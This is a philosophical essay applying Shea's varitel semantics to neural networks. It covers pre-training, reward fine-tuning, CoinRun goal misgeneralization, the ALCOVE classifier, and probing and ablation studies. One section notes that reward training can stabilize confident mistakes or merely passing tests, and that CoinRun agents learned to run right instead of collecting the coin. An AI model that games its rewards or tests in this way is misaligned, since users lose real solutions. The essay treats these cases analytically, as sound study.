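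Rothschild compares this to classical conditioning, in which Pavlov's dog learns to expect food when it hears a bell. But Shea says that classical conditioning by itself does very little to confer specific functions, so the comparison is a problem for anyone who wants to claim that pre-training confers them. Before a new association affects behaviour, its only function is the very general one it inherits from the learning mechanism, as with the loon's call. It can get a much more specific function once it guides behaviour and feedback stabilizes that behaviour.

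Some influential theories also explain classical conditioning as the gradual correction of prediction errors. If correcting errors were enough to give something a specific function, the dog's association should have one as soon as the dog has learned it. Shea can't accept that conclusion, so he needs another way to distinguish the dog from the network.

The most promising difference between the network and Pavlov's dog is that Shea's functions belong to a system's outputs. The dog's expectation is an internal state, and correcting it needn't stabilize anything the dog does, whereas the network's prediction is its output, so pre-training does stabilize accurate prediction of text. But this depends on what we count as the system. If it is a whole chatbot, which uses the network's predictions to write replies, the predictions are internal states, and the case is much more like that of Pavlov's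 dog.

The outcomes that pre-training directly stabilizes concern text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that it is hard to find a function directed at the rest of the world in the task of predicting missing words. It is a separate question whether accurate prediction still requires internal states that represent the world.

#### Rewarding answers

Fine-tuning with examples of good answers is supervised learning again. Fine-tuning with rewards is different, because the model first produces an answer, and its weights are then changed according to that answer's score. This fits Shea's clause on learning, with no need to appeal to near misses or negative reinforcement. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned with rewards to give responses that people judged to be good.

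When the reward comes from people's ratings, the stabilized outcome is an answer that people rate highly. It resembles the child's clapping, whose function is to make a parent smile. True answers get high ratings as long as raters can recognise them, but if raters consistently prefer confident mistakes to hesitant true answers, training stabilizes confident mistakes. If the reward instead depends on whether a program passes a set of tests, training stabilizes passing those tests. It stabilizes solving the user's problem only to the extent that the tests require it.

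Rewards can also stabilize outcomes that take many steps to reach. A model that edits a file, runs a program and reads the result changes its own later inputs, and a reward at the end can reinforce early steps because of what they made possible. A model trained this way fits Butlin's description of a system with goals much better than one that has only been pre-trained.

#### Learning within a prompt

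A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which change its activations but not its weights. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that models may acquire world-directed functions this way.

On Shea's account, it matters how the prompt changes the model's behaviour. If a user supplies five questions with correct answers, the model hasn't yet produced anything that could succeed or fail. Shea discusses a similar case in which people copy a behaviour just because they have seen someone else do it. He says feedback hasn't stabilized that behaviour, though something else may have, such as a history of cultural transmission.

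For a language model, that other source could be pre-training. If using earlier examples helped the model predict text, then the ability to use them has a function, and what the model picks up from a particular prompt can inherit a function from that ability. Inherited functions are sometimes specific. Human infants probably evolved to track people by their faces, so when a baby learns a new face, the function of the new state is to track that person. An ability to continue any pattern of text would confer a much vaguer function.

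It's different if the model answers, the user says the answer is wrong, and the model gets the next question right because of that correction. The output then has a consequence that changes what the model tends to do. Shea's definition doesn't require the change to be in the weights, and he accepts that animals can sometimes learn from a single episode. But the new disposition may last only as long as the conversation, so this is at most a weak form of stabilization.

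### The agent that ran past the coin

In all these cases, the outcome that training stabilized may not be the one the network later produces robustly. A well-known early example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that varied widely, except that the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. Getting the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward available, and ended the level.

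When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out what the agents were doing, the researchers also made the end wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

Moving right was therefore the more robust outcome, since the agents did it wherever the coin was. But the reward depended on getting the coin, and moving right contributed to the reward only by bringing the agent to the coin, much as moving its arm gets the macaque the grape.

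Butlin's explanation of Q-learning, a common kind of reinforcement learning, shows how such a means can become attractive in its own right. The system keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After each action, it adjusts the estimate by a fraction of

*R* + γ*Q*(next) − *Q*(current),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(next) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one step right earns nothing, but a second step reaches a coin worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment is half the value of the formula. After one run, the estimate for the second step is 5. On the next run, the formula for the first step gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25 even though that step has never earned a reward itself. The CoinRun agents used a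 different algorithm, but it too relied on estimates of future reward.

Whether these agents had a task function depends on the conditions we consider. On the training levels, they got the coin despite many obstacles and layouts, so getting the coin was both robust and stabilized. By that standard, getting the coin was their task function, and running past a coin that had moved was a failure. But across levels where the coin could be anywhere, getting it wasn't very robust, while moving right was robust but only indirectly stabilized. Shea notes that the conditions in which a system robustly produces an outcome are usually much the same as those in which the outcome was stabilized, but that wasn't true of these agents.

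The clause about learning doesn't include the word "directly", so its wording leaves open that an indirect contribution is enough. If so, moving right was also a stabilized function, and an agent that ran past the coin would have failed at one task function and succeeded at another. Shea's remarks about the macaque count against this reading.

Later experiments confirmed the basic result and showed how easily it could change. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate above half is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to pursue the coin, since the coin is often on its route.

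Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get it wherever it was. In both cases the reward was still for getting the coin, but more varied training made that outcome robust. The 2023 experiment also tested an agent that kept learning, without reward information, on levels with a randomly placed coin. This agent turned back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck.

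Sometimes the history of rewards doesn't determine which outcome training stabilized. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Every object it had been rewarded for reaching was both yellow and a line, so reaching something yellow and reaching a line had contributed equally to stabilizing its behavior. The researchers call choosing the gem a mistake only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Such an intention would determine the outcome under Shea's design clause, but any content that depended on it would be derived from the designers.

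## Finding the correlations that explain performance

Once the tests for robustness and stabilization have identified a task function, the next step is to find the correlations that explain how the system performs it. Shea starts with a very loose definition of correlation and then narrows it.

One thing carries correlational information about another if its state changes the probability of the other's state. In symbols, *a* being in state F carries correlational information about *b* being in state G if and only if

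P(G*b* | F*a*) ≠ P(G*b*).

The left side is the probability that *b* is in state G given that *a* is in state F. Suppose 30% of the pictures a network receives show cats, but 80% of the pictures that strongly activate a certain unit do. Strong activation of that unit then carries correlational information about cats. It would still do so if the 80% were 31% or 10%, since any difference from 30% is enough, whether higher or lower.

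The psychologist Randy Gallistel objected that this notion is too weak and suggested mutual information instead, which measures how much a whole set of signals reveals about a whole set of conditions. Shea replied that mutual information is also very liberal, and that a measure of the whole set doesn't determine which condition any one signal stands for. He keeps the weak notion and relies on the rest of his theory to narrow down the candidates.

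### Correlations that a system can use

Some correlations are no use to a system because they hold only by accident. Suppose a particular shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who eats green meat and falls ill might avoid everything of that shade, including some vegetables. Suppose the same shade in leaves happens to be a sign of a toxin that protects plants from animals. The person is right to avoid the leaves, but only by luck, because what makes green meat dangerous has nothing to do with leaves.

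To exclude such cases, Shea defines exploitable correlational information. For *a* being in state F to carry it about *b* being in state G, there must be a region for *a* and a region for *b* within which one of these holds:

(i) F*a* raises the probability of G*b* for a univocal reason; or

(ii) F*a* lowers the probability of G*b* for a univocal reason.

A univocal reason is a single reason for the correlation throughout the region. A region is usually a stretch of space and time, but it can also be a set of things, such as one girl's facial expressions during her teens. The correlations for green meat and green leaves each have a univocal reason, but no single reason covers both.

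The same distinction applies to a photo classifier. In family snapshots, a sofa may raise the probability of a cat because many cats live indoors with the people who take the pictures. That reason doesn't apply to a furniture catalogue. A unit that responds to sofas therefore carries exploitable information about cats in the snapshots, but not in the catalogue.

A correlation can determine a representation's content only if it holds in the region where the system produced its outputs robustly and something stabilized them, and is strong enough there to explain the robustness or the stabilization. Shea sets no minimum strength. Even a signal that correlates very weakly with a predator's presence can be worth acting on, because being eaten is so harmful.

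Shea extends the definition to states that vary over a range. Someone who has learned from young trees that two rings mean two years and three rings mean three years can apply the rule to a tree with 42 rings, even if they have never seen a tree that old. The rule works for this tree for the same reason it worked for the young ones. An internal state can likewise track a quantity, with each value of the state corresponding to a different value of the quantity.

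### A device on a line

Shea shows how a system can exploit correlations with a simple device that moves along a line to a power source. He bases it on the circuits that control reaching, which compare where a limb is with where it should be. Some invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the power source is at position 10 and the device has four internal states:

- *r* registers the device's position.
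- *t* stays at 10.
- δ is the difference *t* − *r*.
- *a* is the drive signal, which moves the device by half of δ at each step. (In Shea's version it sets the speed of the wheels.)

The table shows the first four steps from position 2, first with an accurate *r* and then with an *r* that is 3 too high.

| Condition of *r* | Position | *r* | δ | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
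| Accurate | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Accurate | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Accurate | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 too high | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 too high | 4.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 too high | 5.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 3 too high | 6.375 | 9.375 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |

With an accurate *r*, the device gets closer and closer to 10. It also does so from other starting points and after someone pushes it back along the line, so reaching 10 is a robust outcome. Shea admits the robustness isn't great. To add stabilization, he supposes that *t* changes at random until the device happens to reach the power source and recharge, which fixes *t* at its current value. Reaching the power source has then helped produce the disposition to reach it, so reaching it is a task function that comes from learning.

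The state *r* represents the device's position, because it rises and falls with that position and the device uses it to work out how far it has to go. *t* represents the location of the power source, because recharging there fixed its value. δ represents the distance to the power source, because the device calculates it by subtracting *r* from *t*, just as the distance is the source's location minus the device's position. *a* represents the movement it causes, which in Shea's version is the device's velocity.

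*a* is an instruction, so Shea calls its content directive. Descriptive content, by contrast, represents how things are. *t* also has directive content, since the device keeps moving until *r* matches it. But a system can't have only directive contents. Explaining its robustness partly means explaining how it responds to different inputs, which requires some of its states to reflect conditions rather than produce them.

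When *r* reads 3 too high, the device settles at 7, where *r* is 10 and δ is 0. It fails to recharge because *r* misrepresents its position. δ is also wrong, since the power source is still 3 units away, but the subtraction was correct.

The device would take the same path if *r* were accurate and *t* had changed from 10 to 7. The error would then be in *t*, but someone who saw only the device's movements couldn't tell whether *r* or *t* was wrong.

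A reading that is 3 too high is only an error because of how the device learned. Suppose *r* had always read 3 above the true position. The device would then have found the power source when *t* happened to be 13, and recharging would have fixed *t* at that value. It would go on reaching the power source without trouble, and an *r* of 13 would correctly represent position 10. (A device that an earthquake had just assembled by chance would have no past recharging to determine whether stopping at 7 was a failure.)

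### From useful correlations to content

The device's states correlate with many other conditions. *r* correlates with the activity of the sensors that feed into it, and *a* correlates with how fast the wheels turn. If a lamp shines from one end, so the light fades along the line, *r* also correlates with the brightness where the device is, and *t* with the brightness at the power source.

Shea uses unmediated explanatory information, or UE information, to choose between these correlations. UE information is exploitable correlational information that helps to explain how a system performs its task functions, subject to two restrictions. The components that carry it must implement an algorithm for performing those functions, and its role in the explanation must be unmediated. Shea then gives a sufficient condition for content:

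If a component R of a system with task functions carries UE information about condition C, then R represents C.

Explaining how a system performs a task function can mean explaining how the outcome was stabilized, how the system produces it from different inputs and in different conditions, or both.

An algorithm is a series of steps for getting from inputs to a result, and the steps have to make sense given what the states correlate with. If the device added *t* and *r* instead of subtracting, both states would still correlate with the same things, but their sum wouldn't be the distance to anything useful. From position 2, the device would get a δ of 12 and move 6 units to position 8. There δ would be 18, and the next move would take the device far past the power source.

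A correlation with a condition plays a mediated role if the explanation also needs a correlation between that condition and another one. We could explain how the device reaches the power source by saying that *r* correlates with brightness, but we would have to add that brightness correlates with position. If we say that *r* correlates with position, we don't need to add anything. The same reasoning rules out *r*'s correlations with the activity of the sensors and the speed of the wheels.

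The algorithm also limits which contents we can assign to which components. If *r* and δ both represented the device's distance from the power source, we couldn't explain why the device subtracts *r* from *t*. This is true even while the source stays at 10, when the device's position determines that distance. Shea therefore expects different components usually to have different contents. Similarly, if each state of a single component affects later processing differently, he treats correlations that differ from state to state as better candidates, other things being equal.

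Neuroscientists already use a similar method, called model-based fMRI. In a typical experiment, people repeatedly choose between pairs of images, and the chance that each image brings a reward changes over time. The researchers first work out which algorithms could produce the choices people make. They then look for brain areas whose activity varies from trial to trial with the quantities each algorithm uses, such as the expected reward. If one algorithm fits both the choices and the brain activity better than the others, that is evidence that the brain implements it. Shea cautions that the method relies on many assumptions, some of which still lack strong support.

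Shea's condition for content resembles Dretske's account, in which learning recruits an internal state because of what it already indicates. But Shea's condition covers systems in which many components work together, and it doesn't require the correlation to exist before learning begins. The correlation can develop while learning shapes the behaviour, which Shea says happens when someone trains an artificial neural network. This difference matters because engineers usually start training with random weights, so a unit in a middle layer is unlikely to indicate anything useful at first.

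### What the frog's cells represent

Shea's standard example of a mediated explanation is the frog. When something small and dark moves past, a cell in the frog's retina fires and triggers a snap at that location. The firing correlates with both small dark things and food, and either correlation could be used to explain how the reflex helped ancestral frogs survive. But an explanation that starts with small dark things has to add that they are usually edible where frogs live, while one that starts with food is already complete. On Shea's account, the cell therefore represents that there is a nutritious flying object, or a fly, at that location.

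The word "unmediated" is a little misleading, because an insect's size and colour affect the frog's eye directly but its nutritional value doesn't. In a later reply to critics, Shea explains that the word describes the causal explanation of how the reflex was stabilized, not the correlation itself. Eating insects helped ancestral frogs survive because the insects were nutritious, not because they were black. He compares this to weighing an object on scales. Bigger objects are usually heavier, but the scales tip because of the object's mass, not its volume.

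Shea gives much the same answer to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that if flies and little black things had always occurred together in the frog's past, natural selection couldn't favour catching one over the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and two properties can always occur together even if only one of them has a causal effect.

It follows that a state can represent something that has never affected it. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which climb hills at dusk because the red of the sun attracts them. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. No living kimu has encountered a snorf, so Pietroski thinks the kimus must represent redness. If kimus are as simple as Shea's own examples, his account implies that they represent the snorf-free direction. Shea gives little weight to the intuition that this is wrong,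 and suspects that people have it because they imagine kimus consciously seeing red.

The philosopher Karen Neander would reject Shea's contents for both the kimu and the frog. According to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her book, she argues that toads snapping at prey represent something small, dark and moving. Her principles include that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and that later processing must be able to extract a visual state's content from the retina. Being small and dark meets both conditions, but being nutritious doesn't.

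Neander supports her view with detailed evidence from the toad's optic tectum, a visual area of the brain where certain cells respond to moving wormlike shapes. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, points out that the cells respond to these shapes whether or not they are food, and don't respond to food that lacks such a shape. *Moving wormlike shape* therefore describes what the cells respond to better than *toad food* does. Neander also argues that a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made an error, because its detector hasn't malfunctioned.

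Shea replies that catching food depends on the environment as well as the frog, so the frog can fail even when every part of it works properly. He also says that scientists who study how toads track their prey must allow for a difference between what a toad represents and the features it uses to identify it. Finally, suppose a toad moves to a place full of small, dark, moving things that aren't food. On Neander's view, it could represent them all correctly and still starve, so its representations couldn't explain why it was doing badly.

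Neander's content better predicts what a toad will snap at, whereas Shea's is a better guide to whether snapping will benefit the toad. Shea's choice suits his aim of explaining success and failure, but it gives Neander little reason to give up hers. Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, even denies that explaining success is the central aim of cognitive science, noting that meteorologists don't try to explain the badness of hurricanes even though people think of them as bad.

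The disagreement may also be narrower for real brains than for the simplified frog. Shea grants that an early visual signal usually serves several purposes, which would make its content closer to *little black thing*. This matters for networks because many later units typically use an early layer's output.

### The evidential test

Shea adds a practical check, the evidential test. UE information helps a system to succeed, so strengthening the correlation should make success more likely, and weakening it should make success less likely. The best candidate for a state's content is therefore the correlation for which these effects are largest.

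Suppose our device stands on the bench with the lamp, and *r* responds to brightness. *r* matches the light level on 90% of runs, and the light level matches the device's position on 95% of runs. Suppose also that nothing else goes wrong, and that the two kinds of error are independent and never cancel each other. The device then succeeds on 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of runs.

If *r* matched the light perfectly, the device would succeed 95% of the time, because the light sometimes fails to indicate the position correctly. If *r* matched the position perfectly, it would succeed 100% of the time. Weakening the correlations gives the same ranking. Making *r* match the light 10 percentage points less often lowers the success rate by 9.5 points, to 76%. Making it match the position 10 points less often lowers the success rate by 10 points, to 75.5%. Position is therefore the better candidate.

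To run the test, a researcher needs a candidate content for each component, and must then change one correlation while holding everything else fixed. Ideally, the researcher would do this in the conditions in which the behaviour was stabilized. Shea says that testing a system in its current conditions also gives some evidence, to the extent that those conditions resemble the earlier ones.

Sometimes the test can't distinguish between two candidates. If the light level always matched the position, *r* would match both 90% of the time, and perfecting either match would raise the success rate to 100%. But an explanation that started with the light level would still have to mention that the light level matches the position, so position would still be the content. This problem could easily arise in a network if two features always occurred together in its training data.

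The test can also fail if a backup mechanism keeps performance from falling below a certain level. Weakening a correlation would then do no harm, even though strengthening it would help.

In other systems, making a correlation more reliable can even reduce success. Suppose an animal chooses between collections of 10 and 9 objects by comparing two registers, and succeeds if it picks the larger collection. The register for the 10 objects reads 12 on 80% of trials and 2 on the other 20%, while the register for the 9 objects reads 11 on 80% of trials and 1 on the other 20%. Each register is right on average. If their errors are independent, the animal chooses correctly on 84% of trials: when the first register reads 12 (80%), or when it reads 2 and the second reads 1 (4%). If the first register instead always reads 10, it is higher than the second only when the second reads 1, so the animal chooses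 correctly on 20% of trials. The numbers are invented, but Shea mentions this kind of case, in which the noise is lopsided and reducing it in one register leads to more mistakes.

Without some restriction, contrived conditions would score better on the test than real contents. If *r* matched the condition *the device is at this position and nothing is faulty anywhere*, success would be more likely than if *r* matched the position alone. Shea therefore limits the test to natural properties and objects, the kind that could appear in a causal explanation.

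Content depends on how directly a correlation explains performance. The test uses a correlation's effect on success as a guide to this. Because that guide can mislead, Shea treats the test as evidence for unmediated explanatory (UE) information rather than as its definition.

### The indeterminacy that remains

Even when everything works, the account doesn't give the device's states a single precise content. *t* correlates equally strongly with the location of a power source and the location of a place worth reaching. Shea grants that both correlations explain the device's performance equally directly, and concludes that the content of *t* is indeterminate between the two.

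These contents could differ in accuracy. Suppose someone replaced the power source with a shelter that protected the device from damage. Then *t* would be wrong if it represented the location of a power source, but still right if it represented a place worth reaching. We can't tell from Shea's account which content *t* has.

Shea thinks this indeterminacy is the right result for such a simple system, because nothing in its history or processing depends on the difference between the two conditions. He leaves open how best to describe it. Perhaps *t* is correct if either condition holds, or perhaps there is a definite condition, but our words draw finer distinctions than the device does. He says something similar about the frog, whose cells don't distinguish between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, and suggests the loose word "flyish" for what they represent.

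Representational content is usually less indeterminate in systems with more parts. The frog has other ways of getting food, which involve other internal states. If we said that all of these states represented *something worth eating*, we would miss the differences between them, so Shea excludes that content for the cells that detect flies. By the same reasoning, if our device could also learn to go to a cooling fan when it overheated, we could no longer use *a place worth reaching* as the content for both targets.

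The contents of different components also have to fit together. Shea discusses a system in a monkey's brain that judges either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on which is relevant. One of its states could represent that most of the dots are red, or that red is the predominant colour overall. Another could represent that the reward depends on the colour of most of the dots, or on the predominant colour overall. Each state's content is indeterminate on its own, but if we take one state to be about the colour of most of the dots, we have to take the other that way too.

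According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, indeterminacy is among the most important unanswered objections to theories of this kind, despite decades of attempts to answer it, including Shea's. Shea's tolerance of indeterminacy is reasonable as long as the remaining candidates agree about when the system makes a mistake. For example, when the device stops at 7, it has reached neither a power source nor a place worth reaching, and when the frog snaps at a pellet, the pellet is neither a fly nor a flying nutritious object. His defence is weaker when the candidates disagree about the cases we want to explain, as they could for the agent that was rewarded only for reaching yellow lines and later went to a yellow gem instead of a red line.

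### Why content rests on causal explanation

On Shea's account, the causal explanation of stabilization and robustness comes first and settles what a state represents. We can then use that content to explain particular successes and failures. It might seem simpler to say that a state represents whatever content makes best sense of the system's behaviour, but Shea rejects this because it would leave content much more indeterminate. It would also make it hard to show why content explains behaviour, since it would define content as whatever explains behaviour.

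Shea assumes that causes explain their effects whether or not anyone is interested in the explanation. If so, *r* represented the device's position before anyone described it that way, and our interests may determine whether we talk about representation but not what the device represents. Egan argues that the preference for unmediated explanations is itself a matter of theorists' convenience, but Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content against her view.

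If causal explanation turns out to depend on people's interests, content will too. Shea accepts this, but he points out that causal claims throughout the sciences would then also depend on interests, so this would be no more of a problem for content than for anything in biology. The relevant interests would be those that shape causal explanations of stabilization and robustness, not an interest in describing the system as representing things.

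That is a good reply to anyone who thinks content is uniquely subjective, but it wouldn't restore a single correct answer about what a state represents. Two researchers with different interests might give different causal explanations of how training stabilized a network's behaviour. They could then assign different contents to the same pattern of activation, and neither would have to be wrong.

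## Assigning content in a small trained classifier

Shea's main example of a trained network is ALCOVE, a 1992 model of how people learn categories. It has only three layers, so we can go through the candidates for what a middle-layer node represents. Shea supposes that the network controls a machine that sorts objects into two boxes, A and B.

Kruschke designed the network in *ALCOVE* to reproduce human learning, even where people do badly, so he based its structure on an existing psychological theory. Each input node registers one dimension of an object, such as its size or brightness. Each hidden node corresponds to one object from the training set, known as an exemplar, and is more active the more the current object resembles that exemplar. Each output node corresponds to a category and adds up the activities of all the hidden nodes, each multiplied by a weight. The category with the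 higher total is the more likely choice.

For objects that vary in two dimensions, a hidden node's activity in the simplest version is

*a* = exp[−*c*(α₁|*h*₁ − *x*₁| + α₂|*h*₂ − *x*₂|)],

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the current object's values, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the exemplar's, and *c* sets how quickly activity falls as they differ. The attention strengths, α₁ and α₂, determine how much each dimension counts. Training uses gradient descent to adjust these and the output weights.

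Shea says that training gives the network a task function because it replaces weights that tend to put objects in the wrong box and stabilizes those that put them in the right one. Putting a category A object in box A is then a task function of the trained system. (As with any supervised training, this assumes that correcting errors counts as learning with feedback.)

### Six candidates for one node

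Take node 1, the hidden node for exemplar 1, which belongs to category A. Shea points out that its activity raises the probability of six conditions:

1. The input nodes are active in a certain pattern.
2. The object has the visual features characteristic of exemplar 1.
3. The object is exemplar 1.
4. The object has the visual features characteristic of category A.
5. The object belongs to category A.
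6. The object will end up in box A.

Shea concludes that node 1 represents that the object is exemplar 1, because this fits best with what the other layers do. On this reading, the network uses the object's features to recognise which object it is, then uses the object's identity to choose a category. If node 1 represented features or a category instead, one of these two steps would be almost redundant, since it would go from features to features or from category to category. The pattern of input activity fails as a candidate for node 1's content, as the sensor readings did for the device on the line, because it helps to explain the sorting only if we add what the pattern indicates about the object. The output nodes represent both the object's category and the box it will go into.

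The evidential test supports Shea's choices of content for the input and output nodes, but has difficulty with the nodes in between. An input node for brightness helps the network recognise several exemplars from both categories, so tying it more closely to one of them would improve recognition of some objects and worsen it for others. Making the node a better guide to brightness helps most. For an output node, the match with the category matters most.

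Suppose the machine encounters four objects equally often, of which *e*1 and *e*2 belong in A, and *e*3 and *e*4 belong in B. Whenever node 1 is active, the machine uses box A, and the object is *e*1 90% of the time, *e*2 6%, *e*3 2% and *e*4 2%. Activity in node 1 therefore raises the probability of *e*1 from 25% to 90%, and of category A from 50% to 96%. The machine succeeds in 96% of these cases, because box A is correct for both *e*1 and *e*2.

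The table shows what happens if we change these correlations. All figures are percentages of the occasions when node 1 is active.

| Change | *e*1 | *e*2 | *e*3 | *e*4 | Right box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 96 |
| Perfect match with *e*1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect match with category A | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Better match with *e*1, category match unchanged | 96 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 96 |
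| Perfect match with category A, *e*1 match unchanged | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Perfecting either match raises the success rate to 100%, so Shea thinks the test doesn't favor either one. He therefore goes back to the algorithm to decide between them. We learn more about how the network sorts objects from an explanation that goes from features to exemplar to category than from one that already has the category in the middle layer.

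### Exemplar or category?

The last two rows of the table are awkward for Shea. He says to run the test by changing one correlation and holding everything else fixed. A better match with *e*1 gains nothing if the match with category A stays at 96%, while a perfect match with category A gains four points if the match with *e*1 stays at 90%. Applied this strictly, the test favours the category. Shea has some reason to apply it less strictly, because a node that identifies *e*1 perfectly must also identify its category. But at best the test is neutral, so the case for the exemplar has to come entirely from the explanation.

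That case is fairly good, given how often node 1 is inactive when the network encounters objects in category A. Suppose exactly one hidden node is active at a time, each for a quarter of the time. Node 1 is then active for 90% of encounters with *e*1, but for only 48% of encounters with objects in category A. The network handles the whole category only because node 2 covers most of the rest. Saying that both nodes represent category A would leave out this division of labour, which is part of how the machine gets different objects into the same box.

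The exemplar reading has a drawback in the 6% of cases where *e*2 activates node 1. It implies that the node misrepresents the object and the machine succeeds anyway. On the category reading, the node represents the object correctly and the machine succeeds because of this, which is the pattern Shea wants content to explain. He could reply that the mistake is harmless because *e*1 and *e*2 belong in the same box. That is a good explanation, but it relies on the category.

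Training can also blur the distinction between exemplars. Kruschke explains that the attention strengths change so that objects in the same category become more similar for the network and objects in different categories become less similar. For example, category A might contain a small dark object, *e*1, and a small bright one, while B contains a large dark object and a large bright one. Each dimension is coded as 0 or 1, and *c* is 1. With both attention strengths at 1, node 1's activity is 1 for *e*1, 0.37 for the small bright object, 0.37 for the large dark one and 0.14 for the large bright one. If training moves attention to 3 for size and 0.1 for brightness, node 1's activity rises to 0.90 for the small bright object and falls to about 0.05 for both large ones. Node 1 now responds to anything small, so it would be hard to justify calling it a representation of *e*1.

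This wouldn't happen if A contained the small dark object and the large bright one. Neither size nor brightness alone would identify the category, so the network would have to attend to both. With both attention strengths at 3, the large bright object would raise node 1's activity to only 0.002, and the exemplar reading would hold. Whether a hidden node represents an individual object therefore depends on which categories the network learned, so we can't determine it from a diagram of the network.

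Shea also says that training produces the exemplar nodes, but in Kruschke's description the modeller places one at the position of each training object, and training never moves it. Under Shea's condition, the node's content still comes from how its correlations explain the trained sorting, whatever the modeller had in mind, so the content isn't derived. But the modeller's role does make ALCOVE more like Dretske's peanut example than like a network that starts with random weights. Kruschke also describes a version with hidden nodes scattered across the space of possible objects. Many of those nodes would correspond to no training object, so features would be a better candidate for their content, even though the machine would still sort the same objects into the same boxes.

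### Signals without a dedicated user

This reasoning doesn't identify any part of ALCOVE as the consumer of node 1's signal. On a consumer-based theory such as Millikan's, the natural consumer would be everything after the hidden layer. That part succeeds when it puts an object in the right box, so node 1 would represent the object's category. Everything after the input nodes also serves only to choose a box, which makes it hard to explain why those nodes represent size or brightness rather than a rough indication of the category. Shea gets different contents for different layers because he asks how all the components' correlations together explain the sorting.

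This matters more in systems where several processes use the same state. Shea describes the worm *C. elegans*, which makes a balancing movement when it feels pressure at its front end. This reflex would interfere when the worm pushes itself forward, so the signal that drives forward movement also cancels the reflex. That signal plausibly has two contents, an instruction to the motor system to move the worm forward and a report to the balancing mechanism that the worm is moving under its own power.

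A state with several uses can have a single content. People appear to use one register in the parietal cortex to keep track of the number of things they perceive, whether these are objects on a screen or a series of tones. A separate state must represent what kind of thing they are. Shea thinks the register simply represents number, rather than a number of objects on some occasions and a number of tones on others, because a common register explains how people can judge whether they heard more tones than they saw objects. This suggests that a pattern used by many later layers of a network will often have a more general content than it would if only one of those layers used it.

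Signals can also reach the same destination by more than one route. In a simplified version of the monkey's visual system, colour information reaches an area that tracks moving surfaces both directly and through an area that calculates motion in small patches. A consumer-based theory could treat both inputs as one signal about where an object is moving. It would then omit the reason colour is useful, which is that neighbouring patches of the same colour probably belong to the same surface. Many artificial networks have similar shortcuts between layers, and some have loops in which a state affects its own later values, so no part is simply the producer or the consumer.

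Varitel semantics doesn't rely on consumers to determine content, so we need to work out the algorithm for much of the system before we can be confident about the content of any one part. This is easy for ALCOVE, but for a network with billions of weights, researchers have to work from partial evidence, mostly from probes and interventions.

### Correlation, use and training history

A probe is usually a small classifier that researchers train to predict some condition from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry correlational information about that condition. But a powerful probe might compute the answer itself from raw information about the input. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guarded against this in studying a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto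 four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. For each square, a probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off that square, if at all. The smallest probes had only 160 adjustable values and received only the activations for that square. After training on 3,000 games, they did far better on 1,000 new ones than similar probes that received the board itself.

Even a good probe only adds to the list of candidate contents. Probes on ALCOVE's hidden layer could detect the exemplar, its features and its category, but so could probes on the input layer. A strong signal also need not matter to later processing. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a small network that receives one of 350 animals and one of 36 tasks. The task determines which class of the animal's features the network should predict, such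 as its category. The researchers switched off different combinations of units in the layer that represents the task, gave more weight to the combinations that left performance high, and calculated how often each unit was still on. A unit that was on half the time made no difference and had an importance score of 0, while one that was on 95% of the time would score about 0.71. Across ten trained copies of the network, a unit's activity and its importance had a correlation of 0.661, and many very active units had low importance.

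An intervention of this kind shows whether the network uses a state. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to go further and replace one state with another in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-describe each layer's activations using 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the words of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features that were active for more than 1% of words and word fragments in a large body of text. They treated the connected groups that remained as candidates for representing a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as *capital city of*.

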